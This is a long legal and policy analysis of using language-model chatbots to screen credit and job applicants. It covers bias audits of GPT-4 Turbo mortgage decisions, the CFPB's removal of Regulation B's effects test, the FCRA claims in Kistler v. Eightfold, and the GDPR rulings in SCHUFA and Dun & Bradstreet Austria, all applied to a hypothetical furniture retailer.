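Bowen and colleagues also ran a paired audit using 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022. They made six versions of each, labelling the applicant Black or white and setting the credit score at 640, 715 or 790, then asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. In further tests they replaced the race label with names or cities that suggested race. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) summarised the results in slides for a finance conference.

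| What differed between otherwise identical applications | Approval rate | Interest rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled Black rather than white | 8.5 points lower | 0.35 points higher |
| Black-sounding rather than white-sounding name | 1.3 points lower | 0.10 points higher |
| City with the state's highest rather than lowest Black share | No clear difference | 0.06 points higher |
| Aged 70 rather than 30 | 1.6 points lower | 0.17 points higher |

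The results for names are a better guide than the 8.5-point gap to what would happen at the retailer, because the name is on every form and the office manager has no reason to type a customer's race into the prompt. A name affected approvals less than a sixth as much as a racial label did.

Bowen and colleagues calculate that the Black label lowered the chance of approval as much as a 120-point drop in credit score would. That figure is large partly because credit scores had so little effect on the model's approvals. For interest rates, where the score mattered more, the equivalent was 30 points. The gaps were wider for riskier applicants. At a credit score of 654, a Black applicant was 13.3 percentage points less likely to be approved and would pay roughly $35,000 more in interest over 30 years on an average loan.

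Adding the words "use no bias" to the two questions eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. Similar instructions failed in the hiring tests once the prompt described the employer, and Bowen and colleagues didn't test a lending prompt with comparable context. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports that racial gaps in interest rates were generally smaller and less frequent when the prompt included more financial details. Even then, four of the five models showed a larger gap than an earlier study had found after controlling for similar details.

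When GPT-4 Turbo was given no racial information, the interest rates it suggested tracked those of real lenders and helped predict which borrowers would fall behind. But once Bowen and colleagues accounted for borrowers' credit scores, neither the model's rates nor the real lenders' rates detectably improved the prediction. A retailer that already has a customer's credit score might therefore learn little about her risk by asking a chatbot.

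Bowen and colleagues also argue that the racial gap makes no commercial sense, because Black and white borrowers fell behind at similar rates. Their evidence is thin. With 1,000 loans, the estimated difference of 1.1 percentage points has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and only about 10% of borrowers fell behind overall. The audit doesn't depend on this argument, because the paired applications were identical apart from race.

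Bowen and colleagues ran the main experiment in April 2024. They found similar patterns in eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, but providers have since replaced these models, and newer tests mostly find no gap. Tripathy and Buckmann gave Gemma 3 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the name. It approved 27.27% of those with typically White names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black one. With so few split decisions, the test would very probably have detected a gap as large as the 1.3 points that names produced in GPT-4 Turbo. Two other open models also showed no gap.

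Vohra and Ravikiran tested lending decisions using consumer credit files, which are closer to store credit than mortgages are. The five models they tested approved 56% of the applications, with no significant difference between groups. The study used only 12 invented files, and its ranking test was too coarse to rule out a small penalty against minority applicants. Still, the evidence suggests a name alone makes little difference when a lender asks a current model a simple question about a loan.

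Models can still get the application wrong. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models prepare mortgages, including unusual cases. The best commercial models scored 80.8% on F1, which penalises both missed items and false alarms. A method for adjusting the models' confidence raised the best score to 83.6%. If the retailer's chatbot misread a payslip, the retailer could refuse a customer over an incorrect debt ratio and then report that figure to her in good faith.

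The models also showed a systematic bias, linked to non-English names, in whom they classed as foreign. A lender may ask about immigration status in some circumstances, but the Act bans discrimination based on national origin. A model that infers status from a surname could lead staff to demand extra documents from citizens. An audit that counts only approvals would miss these demands if the applicants produced the documents and got their loans.

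### The removal of the effects test

Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised disparate impact in credit, which it called the "effects test". In November 2025, the bureau proposed removing the test. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged on April 22, 2026. Since July 21, Regulation B has stated that the Act does not provide for an effects test. Neutral criteria now breach the regulation only if they serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people because of a protected trait.

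The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) concludes from the wording of the Act that it covers only intentional discrimination. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court looked for words about the consequences of an action and not just the state of mind behind it. Congress used such words in the employment statutes ("otherwise adversely affect") and in the Fair Housing Act ("otherwise make unavailable"), but the credit statute only makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and other traits. The bureau adds that the effects test may push lenders to consider race when setting policies, which the Act was meant to stop.

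Consumer advocates reply that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" to describe disparate impact in *Griggs*, and that Congress chose the same phrase for the credit statute a few years later. The bureau seems right to answer that the Court used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably in that case, so the choice of phrase proves little.

The advocates have a stronger argument from the Fair Housing Act's separate ban on discrimination in home lending. That ban also doesn't mention consequences, yet the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that it covers disparate impact. The bureau replies that the Court barely explained this holding, and that the earlier case it relied on involved a provision with words about effects right beside it. The credit statute has no such words beside its ban. The distinction is reasonable, but it would give two very similarly worded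 bans on lending discrimination different meanings because of the sentences around them.

The two sides also disagree about the history. When Congress added race to the Act in 1976, a Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, with *Griggs* as a guide. The bureau acknowledges this but gives more weight to the statutory text. Some of its supporters add that the committee was writing two years after Congress chose the key words, but that point is weak because, by the bureau's own account, Congress re-enacted the whole Act in 1976.

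Advocates also point to the Act's rules on punitive damages, under which courts consider whether a violation was intentional. This implies that some violations are unintentional, but those could be errors such as a late notice, which have nothing to do with disparate impact. According to commenters on the rule, the Ninth Circuit has held that the Act covers disparate impact, while the D.C. and Sixth Circuits have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

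### The court challenge

On May 27, 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance, the advocacy group Rise Economy and two companies that test lending models for bias, BLDS and SolasAI, sued to have the amendment struck down. They argue that it contradicts the Act and that the bureau didn't properly answer the comments. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the amendment took effect on schedule. Judge Beryl Howell of the federal trial court in Washington has given both sides until January 12, 2027 to finish their written arguments, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a blog for the industry's lawyers. The blog predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the bureau.

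A refused customer doesn't have to wait for that ruling to bring her own claim. Under *Loper Bright*, she can ask a court to disregard the bureau's reading of the Act. But the Act protects a lender that follows a bureau regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes the regulation down. The retailer could raise this defence for any refusal since July 21, so a victory for the National Fair Housing Alliance might come too late to help people refused in the meantime.

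### What the customer can still claim

Disparate treatment remains unlawful. If the customer could show that the chatbot would have approved her under a white-sounding name, she would have a good argument that the retailer treated her worse because of her race. The retailer would reply that nobody there intended to. Courts have not settled whether a model's response to a name counts as disparate treatment by the lender.

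A city is a harder case than a name. GPT-4 Turbo suggested slightly higher rates for cities with more Black residents. Under the old effects test, an applicant could have challenged a similar pattern without proving intent. The amended regulation would require her to show that someone designed or applied the criterion to disadvantage people of her race, which is hardly possible if the retailer didn't know that the city affected the chatbot's advice.

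The applicant's best federal claim may be that the retailer gave her a false reason for the refusal, because she wouldn't have to prove discrimination. She can sue for her actual losses, punitive damages of up to $10,000 and her lawyer's fees. Regulation B excuses clerical and computer errors only if the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent them. A retailer that copies the chatbot's explanation into its letters without checking it has no such procedures.

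She also has a better chance of getting the evidence than the rejected tenant had. Regulation B requires lenders to keep an application, and the recorded information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months. The bureau left this rule unchanged too. The chat in which the model assessed her seems to count as recorded information.

Other laws still cover disparate impact. The Fair Housing Act applies to loans to buy or improve a home and loans secured by one, but not to store credit for a sofa, so she would need state law. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a credit-discrimination statute, though not all of them cover disparate impact. It names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may violate state law.

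### The Earnest settlement

Before the bureau amended Regulation B, Massachusetts had shown how a state could enforce such a law. In July 2025 its attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company that used AI models in its underwriting. She alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had trained them on discretionary decisions by its staff.

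One factor Earnest used was the average rate at which former students of an applicant's college defaulted on their loans. This judges an applicant partly by other people's records, although it is neutral on its face and may well help to predict repayment. Campbell alleged that it put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. She also objected to a rule that automatically refused applicants because of their immigration status, and to the reasons Earnest gave in its refusal notices. Earnest settled before any court ruled on the allegations. Besides paying the money, it agreed to test its models, put written controls in place and report to Campbell's office.

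Earnest had built its own models and could remove a factor from them, whereas the furniture retailer can't see or remove the factors its chatbot uses and has never tested the results. Campbell's complaint about the lack of testing would therefore apply at least as well to the retailer. But her office would first have to find out about the chatbot, and it would probably give priority to a lender with thousands of borrowers over a furniture shop.

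## Kistler v. Eightfold: whether a generated assessment is a consumer report

Lenders must explain a refusal, but US employers generally don't have to tell a rejected applicant why. If an employer relies on a consumer report, however, such as a criminal background check, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA) entitles the applicant to see the report before the employer rejects her, and to dispute it. In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, which sells software that scores candidates for large employers, arguing that its scores are consumer reports. If a court agrees, lawyers will probably make the same argument about chatbots.

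### The two definitions

Only a consumer reporting agency can produce a consumer report, so an assessment has to satisfy the definitions of both terms.

A consumer report is any communication of information by a consumer reporting agency that bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. The information must also be used, expected to be used or collected as a factor in deciding whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or another purpose the Act lists.

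A hiring score meets most of these requirements fairly easily. A prediction of how well someone will do a job very likely bears on their personal characteristics. The score need only be one factor in the decision, so it doesn't help an employer to show that it gave the score little weight. That would matter under Chang's test for suppliers.

The definition of an agency is more demanding. According to the text in Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Warns of FCRA Implications Associated with the Use of Workplace Tracking* (2024), an agency is a person or company that:

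- charges fees or dues, or works as a nonprofit cooperative
- regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers, even if that is only part of what it does
- does this for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties
- uses a means of interstate commerce, such as the internet, to prepare or furnish the reports

### What the employer and the agency must do

Suppose the furniture retailer pays an ordinary background-check company for a report on a warehouse applicant. The Act requires these steps:

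1. Before getting the report, the retailer tells him about it in a separate document, and he authorises it in writing. The retailer certifies to the agency that it has done this, will follow the later steps and won't use the report to discriminate.
2. If the retailer intends to reject him because of the report, it first sends him a copy and a summary of his rights, and gives him time to respond.
3. If it then rejects him, it sends a notice that names the agency and explains how to get a free copy and dispute the contents.
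4. If he disputes something, the agency investigates and corrects or deletes whatever is wrong or unverifiable.

The agency must also follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy" and, on request, tell the applicant what information it holds about him and where it came from. Landlords and lenders must notify the applicant after refusing him, but they don't have to give him a copy of the report beforehand.

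The employer has these duties only if its supplier is an agency. A manager who looks up an applicant in a search engine owes the applicant nothing under the Act, because no agency supplied a report.

### The claims against Eightfold

The plaintiffs set out their case in Outten & Golden's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*. Erin Kistler, who has 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for jobs at PayPal and got no interview. Sruti Bhaumik applied to Microsoft and received an automated rejection two days later. Both employers use Eightfold. The women allege that they never received the separate disclosure or a copy of any report.

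Eightfold gives each candidate a Match Score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. The plaintiffs' lawyers describe the calculation mainly from an article by one of the company's engineers. The software compares the candidate's skills and job titles with the vacancy. It predicts her future job titles and how likely she is to join that kind of company, and compares her with people who have done the job well. It then combines these results into one prediction, based on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes. The plaintiffs allege that employers often discard low-ranked candidates before anyone opens their applications.

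The plaintiffs' case is stronger if Eightfold adds information that the applicant didn't supply. They allege that it collects material from blogs, conference records and professional sites such as LinkedIn, and they cite its privacy policy as support for the claim about professional sites. They also allege that it gathered Kistler's location and web-tracking data, but only "upon information and belief", meaning they can't yet document it. Their own step-by-step account of the score doesn't include location or tracking data.

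Eightfold told the press that it does "not scrape social media and the like", according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*. The National Law Review reports that Eightfold also said its platform uses data "intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers". A candidate arguably shares a public LinkedIn profile intentionally, so the denial may not cover such profiles.

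In April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that employers build its software into their own HR systems for internal use, and that the software analyses information consumers provide (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In July it added that it doesn't compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports. It called the Act a lasting solution, "just to a different problem" (brief quoted in MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026).

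The case is now in the same federal trial court as *Mobley*. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still treated the case as undecided on October 1, and the court does not appear to have ruled on Eightfold's motion by December. To win that motion, Eightfold has to show that it wouldn't be a consumer reporting agency even if the plaintiffs' account is true, so denying that it gathers outside data isn't enough.

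### Whether the supplier intended to furnish reports

The most important precedent concerns mortgages. Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that buys home loans from lenders, licenses software that lenders use to check whether Fannie Mae would buy a particular loan. Lenders used it to generate eight reports on Richard and Kristin Zabriskie, three of which wrongly showed a recent foreclosure. A jury awarded the couple $30,000.

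The Ninth Circuit reversed that result 2–1 in *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019). The majority held that a company is a consumer reporting agency only if it specifically intends to furnish consumer reports to third parties. Fannie Mae intended to tell lenders which loans it would buy. The couple argued that some lenders would inevitably use the findings to decide whether to lend at all, but the majority held that this effect didn't establish Fannie Mae's purpose.

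The ruling binds the court hearing *Kistler*, but it helps Eightfold less than it might seem to, because Fannie Mae was assessing loans for its own purchases, while Eightfold sells assessments to employers and isn't hiring anyone itself.

An earlier version of the *Zabriskie* opinion would have helped Eightfold more. In January 2019, according to The WBK Firm's *9th Circuit*, the judges reasoned that the person who uses a tool performs the act, not the tool's maker. In October they replaced that opinion with one that assumed Fannie Mae assembled or evaluated information, and that decided the case solely on the question of purpose. Eightfold can still make the argument about tools, but it can't cite *Zabriskie* as having settled it.

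In the other leading case, *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters*, Georgia's health department rejected a job applicant, Lindsey Kidd, because a report from CLEAR, an online database of personal records, falsely showed a conviction for theft. The Second Circuit held in 2019 that Thomson Reuters was not a consumer reporting agency. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, the company had told users at every point of entry not to use CLEAR for purposes the Act covers, and had made them affirm that they understood.

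A company can't avoid the Act merely by disclaiming the intent to furnish reports, because judges look at everything it did. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Second Circuit Sets Standard for Defining a Consumer Reporting Agency* (2019) explains that in *Kidd* they found the company's precautions numerous and effective, although Kidd's application still failed. Eightfold could hardly use this defence, since it sells its product for hiring, but a chatbot provider might.

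### A pasted application and a web profile

The retailer's office manager could use the chatbot to assess a warehouse applicant in two ways. She could paste in his application and ask for a score, or she could type his name and town and ask it to search the web and write a profile that mentions anything worrying.

| Element | Pasted application | Web profile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The provider charges a fee | Yes, the subscription | Yes, the subscription |
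| It regularly assembles or evaluates information on people | Arguable, because the model evaluates what the retailer assembled | More likely, because the software also finds and combines the information |
| Its purpose is to furnish consumer reports to third parties | Very doubtful | Doubtful, unless it promotes the product for this |
| The output bears on character or personal characteristics | Probably, if it rates him | Almost certainly |
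| The output is a factor in hiring | Yes | Yes |

When the retailer pastes the application into the chatbot, it gets back an opinion on facts it already had. The *Zabriskie* majority noted that Fannie Mae's software gave lenders no evaluation or information beyond what they or the credit bureaus had supplied. The comparison isn't perfect, because a score out of ten is arguably a new evaluation. But a court could easily treat the chatbot as part of the retailer's own decision-making. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) considers this possible even for Eightfold if employers supply most of the data.

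The web profile adds facts that neither the retailer nor the applicant provided. In a 2024 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reasoned that a company that scores workers could be assembling or evaluating information if it used data from sources other than the employer receiving the score. A web search is such a source. The bureau rescinded the circular in 2025, as Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* notes. The Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces the Act, never joined it. A court could still find the reasoning persuasive.

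Some older defences also help less with a profile that a chatbot builds from the web. Mintz's *California District Court Holds LinkedIn's Reference Searches* (2015) describes a suit by job applicants over a LinkedIn feature that let recruiters find people who had worked with a candidate. The court dismissed the claim in 2015, partly because members had given LinkedIn the information to share it. A chatbot may find a local news story that the applicant never wanted anyone to share, or one about someone else with the same name.

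The Act also exempts information that is solely about dealings between the consumer and whoever makes the report. The National Law Review raises this as a possible issue for Eightfold, since applicants apply through its web pages. The exemption wouldn't help the chatbot's provider, which has had no dealings with the retailer's applicant.

The element of purpose remains the applicant's main obstacle. A provider offers web search for recipes, train times and almost anything else. It may well know that some customers look up job applicants, but under *Zabriskie* a predictable use isn't enough to establish purpose. The applicant's best evidence would be the provider's own promotion, such as an advertisement for researching candidates. A start-up that built a background-profile service on someone else's model would also struggle to deny its purpose.

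If the provider isn't a consumer reporting agency, the retailer also avoids the duties that come with using a consumer report. Suppose the chatbot confuses the applicant with a namesake who has a theft conviction, and the manager rejects him. If a background-check company had made the same mistake, the retailer would have had to show him the report before rejecting him. Because the mistake came from a chatbot, he may never learn about it.

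### What applicants would gain

An applicant suing under this Act only has to show that there was a consumer report and that the employer or the agency skipped a required step. She doesn't have to prove discrimination, so she needs no statistics about other applicants and no evidence that the model is biased.

For each willful violation of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, Kistler can recover between $100 and $1,000 without proving a loss, and possibly punitive damages. In a class action covering a million applicants, one such violation each would cost Eightfold $100 million to $1 billion. But the Supreme Court held in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007) that a company doesn't willfully violate the Act if it follows a mistaken but reasonable reading of it. Eightfold has a decent argument that its reading was reasonable, since courts have not settled how the Act applies to generated scores. Without a willful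 violation, applicants would have to prove negligence and actual losses.

An applicant who still wants the job may value a copy of the report before rejection more than the money. The copy is most useful for correcting factual errors. The man with the namesake can show that he has no conviction while the retailer can still reconsider. A candidate with a Match Score of 2.5 can correct a wrong job title, but she can't easily prove that she deserved a 4. The Act also doesn't require an agency to disclose "risk scores or predictors" on request. That exemption might cover the Match Score, although the employer would still have to give her a copy of the report before rejecting her.

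### The case against extending the Act

In *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, the trial lawyer Polenberg (2026) argues that courts should leave this problem to legislators. A company that sells database software doesn't become a reporting agency just because customers store personal data in it. He would ask who gathered and analysed the applicant's information, who delivered a report to someone else, and who controlled the system. In his view, AI software only responds to prompts, so the employer that runs it produces the assessment.

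The point about prompts is weak, because credit bureaus also send out reports only when a customer asks. A better distinction is that a bureau chooses to compile files on people in advance, while a chatbot provider usually has no file on the applicant until someone types his name. Polenberg's questions work well for the pasted application, which the retailer gathered itself. For the web profile, the answer is less favorable to the provider, because its software chose the sources.

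The statute's age isn't a strong objection either. Its definitions don't depend on any particular technology, as Eightfold accepts, and during the 1970 debates a member of Congress warned that computers could reduce a person's character to "impersonal 'blips'" and make him unemployable.

More seriously, an agency's duties would suit a chatbot provider badly. The *Zabriskie* judges made a similar point about Fannie Mae, which would have needed trained staff to explain files to borrowers it was never meant to deal with. A chatbot provider would have to verify who was asking about each person and why, and be ready to disclose and defend what its model had written. To do that, it would need to monitor conversations and keep records it might otherwise delete. This would give it a reason to build files on millions of people, even though Congress passed the law partly to protect privacy.

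Legislators could avoid this by requiring the employer to show an applicant any outside information that software found about him before rejecting him because of it, whether or not the software's provider is an agency. The retailer's manager already has the profile on her screen, so she could send him a copy with very little effort.

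## SCHUFA and Dun and Bradstreet Austria: when a score counts as the decision

In the European Union, a rejected applicant can ask to see a chatbot's score without proving that it is a consumer report. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people access to the personal data that a business processes about them, which includes a score out of ten. It also restricts decisions made by software alone. The regulation covers the furniture retailer's jobs, flats and store credit.

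Most of the duties fall on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data. A company that only processes data on a controller's behalf is a processor and has fewer duties.

### Article 22

Under Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention. Despite the wording, Article 22 is a prohibition, and a business can break it even if the applicant never complains. There are three exceptions:

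- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented

A business that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.

The furniture retailer would probably rely on the contract exception. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. The retailer has 180, which its office manager could read in a few days. Consent is doubtful too, because an applicant who wants the job can't easily say no.

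Even if an exception applied, the retailer would have to offer human review, and a business that started using a chatbot this way without planning to would have had no reason to set that up. A manager who pastes in whole résumés will also eventually include sensitive data, such as a mention of someone's medical leave. An automated decision can't be based on information about health, ethnic origin or union membership without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

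### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase some she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it said were a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

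The data protection authority in the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she appealed to an administrative court. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's top court, whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, that it is one if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

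Article 22 has three conditions. There must be a decision, a term the Court read broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The decision must be solely automated, as SCHUFA's scoring was. It must also significantly affect the person, and here the Court relied on the German judges' finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

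The Court in effect treated SCHUFA's score, rather than the bank's refusal, as the decision. A bank employee might have had a say in the refusal, but SCHUFA produced the score automatically.

The Court worried that if it treated the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision, two companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. OQ could then have asked only the bank to explain the refusal, and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would know but wouldn't have to tell her, because it wouldn't have made the decision.

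SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception applied. The only possible basis for one was a German statute on credit scores, and the German judges seriously doubted that it was compatible with EU law. The CJEU left that question to them.

The outcome depended heavily on how the banks behaved. Commentary on the constitutional-law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding. *Who is making the automated decisions*, a note by the law firm Bristows, adds that a supplier's score may fall outside Article 22 if its customers rely heavily on other factors. A supplier can therefore be in breach because of how its customers use its score, and Chang's test for agents has the same difficulty.

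### When a manager draws strongly on a ranking

If the retailer's office manager rejects everyone who scores below six without opening their files, the refusals are automated and the applicants don't need to rely on *SCHUFA*. Sending the emails herself makes little difference, because the 2018 guidelines require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

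*SCHUFA* helps the applicants if she does open the files, but only glances at each one with the chatbot's score beside it and nearly always agrees with the score. The retailer would say that a person decided, but the applicants could reply that the score was the decision because she drew strongly on it.

The CJEU ruled only on a score that one company produced and another used, and it wanted to close a gap in legal protection between the two. But its broad reading of "decision" doesn't depend on how many companies take part. It would also be odd for Article 22 to cover a retailer that buys a score but not one that generates the same score with a chatbot. A court would probably extend the ruling to the retailer using the chatbot, though that retailer has a respectable argument against it.

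The Court set no threshold for "strongly", and its phrase "almost all cases" is a poor guide to hiring. If banks lend to most applicants but refuse nearly everyone with a low score, the score clearly affects their decisions. With 180 applicants for two jobs, the retailer will refuse nearly everyone with a low score even if the manager ignores the scores.

The shortlist is more informative. Suppose 140 of the 180 applicants score below six and the manager shortlists 20. If her choices had nothing to do with the scores, about 15 or 16 of the 20 would be low scorers. If none were, she either followed the scores or independently preferred applicants who had scored well. To tell which, someone would need to know whether she read the files before or after seeing the scores, and how long she spent on them.

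### How an applicant could prove it

The applicant should start by asking the retailer for her personal data. The retailer has a month to reply, which it can extend if the request is complicated. The data includes her score, even though the retailer generated it, and she is entitled to it whether the decision was automated or made by the manager.

One score doesn't show how the manager treated the other 179 people, so the next step is a complaint to the national data protection authority. The authority can require the retailer to hand over whatever it needs to investigate, including the chat and the times of the rejection emails. If the manager rejected 160 people in the ten minutes after the chatbot answered, she spent less than four seconds on each, on average. The GDPR also requires controllers to be able to show that they process data lawfully, so a retailer that says its manager read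 every file should have evidence that she did.

This is a considerable advantage over the American cases, in which the plaintiffs suing Workday have struggled to get data from its customers. But it can take a long time. The authority in Hesse took more than a year and a half to reject OQ's complaint, and the CJEU ruled more than five years after she made it. An authority might also not prioritize a complaint about two warehouse jobs.

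### Who is the controller

SCHUFA was a controller that collected data on people for its own business and sold scores to lenders. A chatbot provider with a business customer is usually in a different position. The retailer decides to assess warehouse applicants, chooses which files to upload and uses the result. The provider processes the files on the retailer's instructions, normally under a contract that describes it as a processor.

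The retailer, not the provider, therefore owes the applicants the explanation and the human review. As a processor, the provider must help the retailer answer applicants' requests as far as possible, but it owes that duty to the retailer.

The provider isn't a controller of the scoring, because a controller decides the purpose of the processing as well as the means, and the provider didn't know that anyone was hiring. An applicant could argue that it is a controller too because its model supplied the standard for comparing people, and this argument has some force if the manager asked only for "the best five". The provider would become a controller if it used the files for its own purposes, such as training its next model, but that wouldn't make it responsible for the score.

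The retailer must explain the ranking without being able to see inside the model, and the provider that can see inside it has no duty to explain. This partly recreates the gap that worried the CJEU in *SCHUFA*. The gap is narrower here because the retailer has the prompt, the files and the answer, whereas the bank had only a score.

If the office manager uses her personal account, the retailer is still the controller of the screening, because she is doing its work for its purposes. It can't pass the responsibility to her unless she was using the applicants' data for her own purposes. But the retailer then lacks the processing contract with the provider that the GDPR requires. Consumer terms may also let the provider use conversations to improve its models, in which case she has disclosed the applicants' details to another controller without telling them.

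The practical problem is worse because, when an applicant asks for her score, the retailer has to get it from an employee's account. If the employee has left the company or deleted the chat, the retailer may have nothing to send. The retailer would then be in breach of its own duties, but the applicant would still be without her evidence.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The second judgment is about what the controller has to explain. A mobile phone company refused a contract costing €10 a month to a customer known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. An Austrian court held in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved, or properly explained why it couldn't. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent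 her a score that showed very good credit.

CK tried to enforce the ruling, and the court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show the person which of her data the controller used. Sending her a complicated formula or describing every step isn't enough. A controller also can't refuse because the calculation is too complex to explain.

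The Court linked the right to an explanation with the right to contest a decision, since CK could hardly challenge a refusal she didn't understand. It suggested that the Austrian court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. It also held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the favourable score it had sent her and the unfavourable one that had led to the refusal.

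The company had relied on trade secrecy, and an Austrian statute generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that national law can't decide in advance whether the applicant gets access. A controller that wants to protect a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

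CK had won in 2019 and was still trying to find out why she couldn't have a phone contract in 2025.

### Explaining a language model's ranking

Both judgments concerned conventional credit scores, in which a fixed formula gives the same number for the same data. Nobody can fully explain how a large language model arrived at a ranking, but the CJEU didn't ask for a full explanation, and the retailer can provide most of what the court required. The table assumes that the ranking was an automated decision.

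| What the applicant wants | Is she entitled to it? | Can the retailer supply it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her score and anything the chatbot wrote about her | Yes, as her personal data | Yes, if it kept the chat |
| The criteria the manager typed in | Yes, in substance, as part of the procedure | Yes, if it kept the prompt |
| Whether different facts about her would have changed the result | Probably, as one way of explaining it | Yes, by running the prompt again while the model is available |
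| A full record of the model's internal calculations | No | No |
| The other applicants' files | Only as far as an authority or court allows | Yes |

The third row is the most promising. It requires testing one fact at a time, as with the sofa customer. Passing on the chatbot's own explanation, which may not reflect how it reached its answer, would repeat Dun & Bradstreet's mistake of sending CK an account that didn't match the real assessment.

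A ranking is harder to test than a decision on a single loan application, since the result may depend on who else applied and the order in which the files appeared. The retailer would have to upload the whole folder again for each test. It can't show the files to the applicant, so a dispute about the test might have to go to the authority.

Repeating the request could also show that the score varies from run to run. Suppose the applicant scored five and the pass mark was six. The manager uploads the identical folder 20 more times, and the applicant scores at least six in nine of those runs. An honest explanation would have to include the fact that she failed partly by chance. The GDPR's preamble calls for appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and for measures to minimise errors, and it is hard to see how a single run of this prompt could qualify.

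If the provider has withdrawn the model, or the manager kept no record of her prompt, the retailer may be unable to explain the decision. A controller that can't provide the explanation when an applicant asks for it is in breach, but the CJEU didn't say that using an unexplainable model is unlawful in itself. The US consumer bureau reached roughly that conclusion about lenders in 2022. The AI Act has a separate right to an explanation, with different conditions.

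The applicant can get the explanation, a review by a person and compensation for any damage she can prove. These remedies are worth having, but they don't get her the job, which the retailer has probably given to someone else by then.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. AK Europa's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the article's general ban and make automated decisions easier.

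National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), from the digital-rights network EDRi, welcomed a Council text that appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a lobbying letter from April, complained that the next draft was practically the same as current law.

In June, one change remained in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of the governments' position. Its preamble states that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present, an applicant can argue that the retailer didn't need the chatbot because the manager could have read 180 files. Under the June wording, that argument wouldn't be enough by itself. The retailer would still have to show why the automated decision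 was necessary, and saving a few days' reading is not a strong reason.

The governments agreed their position on October 21, 2026. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), Parliament is due to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can the two sides negotiate. The current Article 22 applies until they agree on a text and it takes effect.

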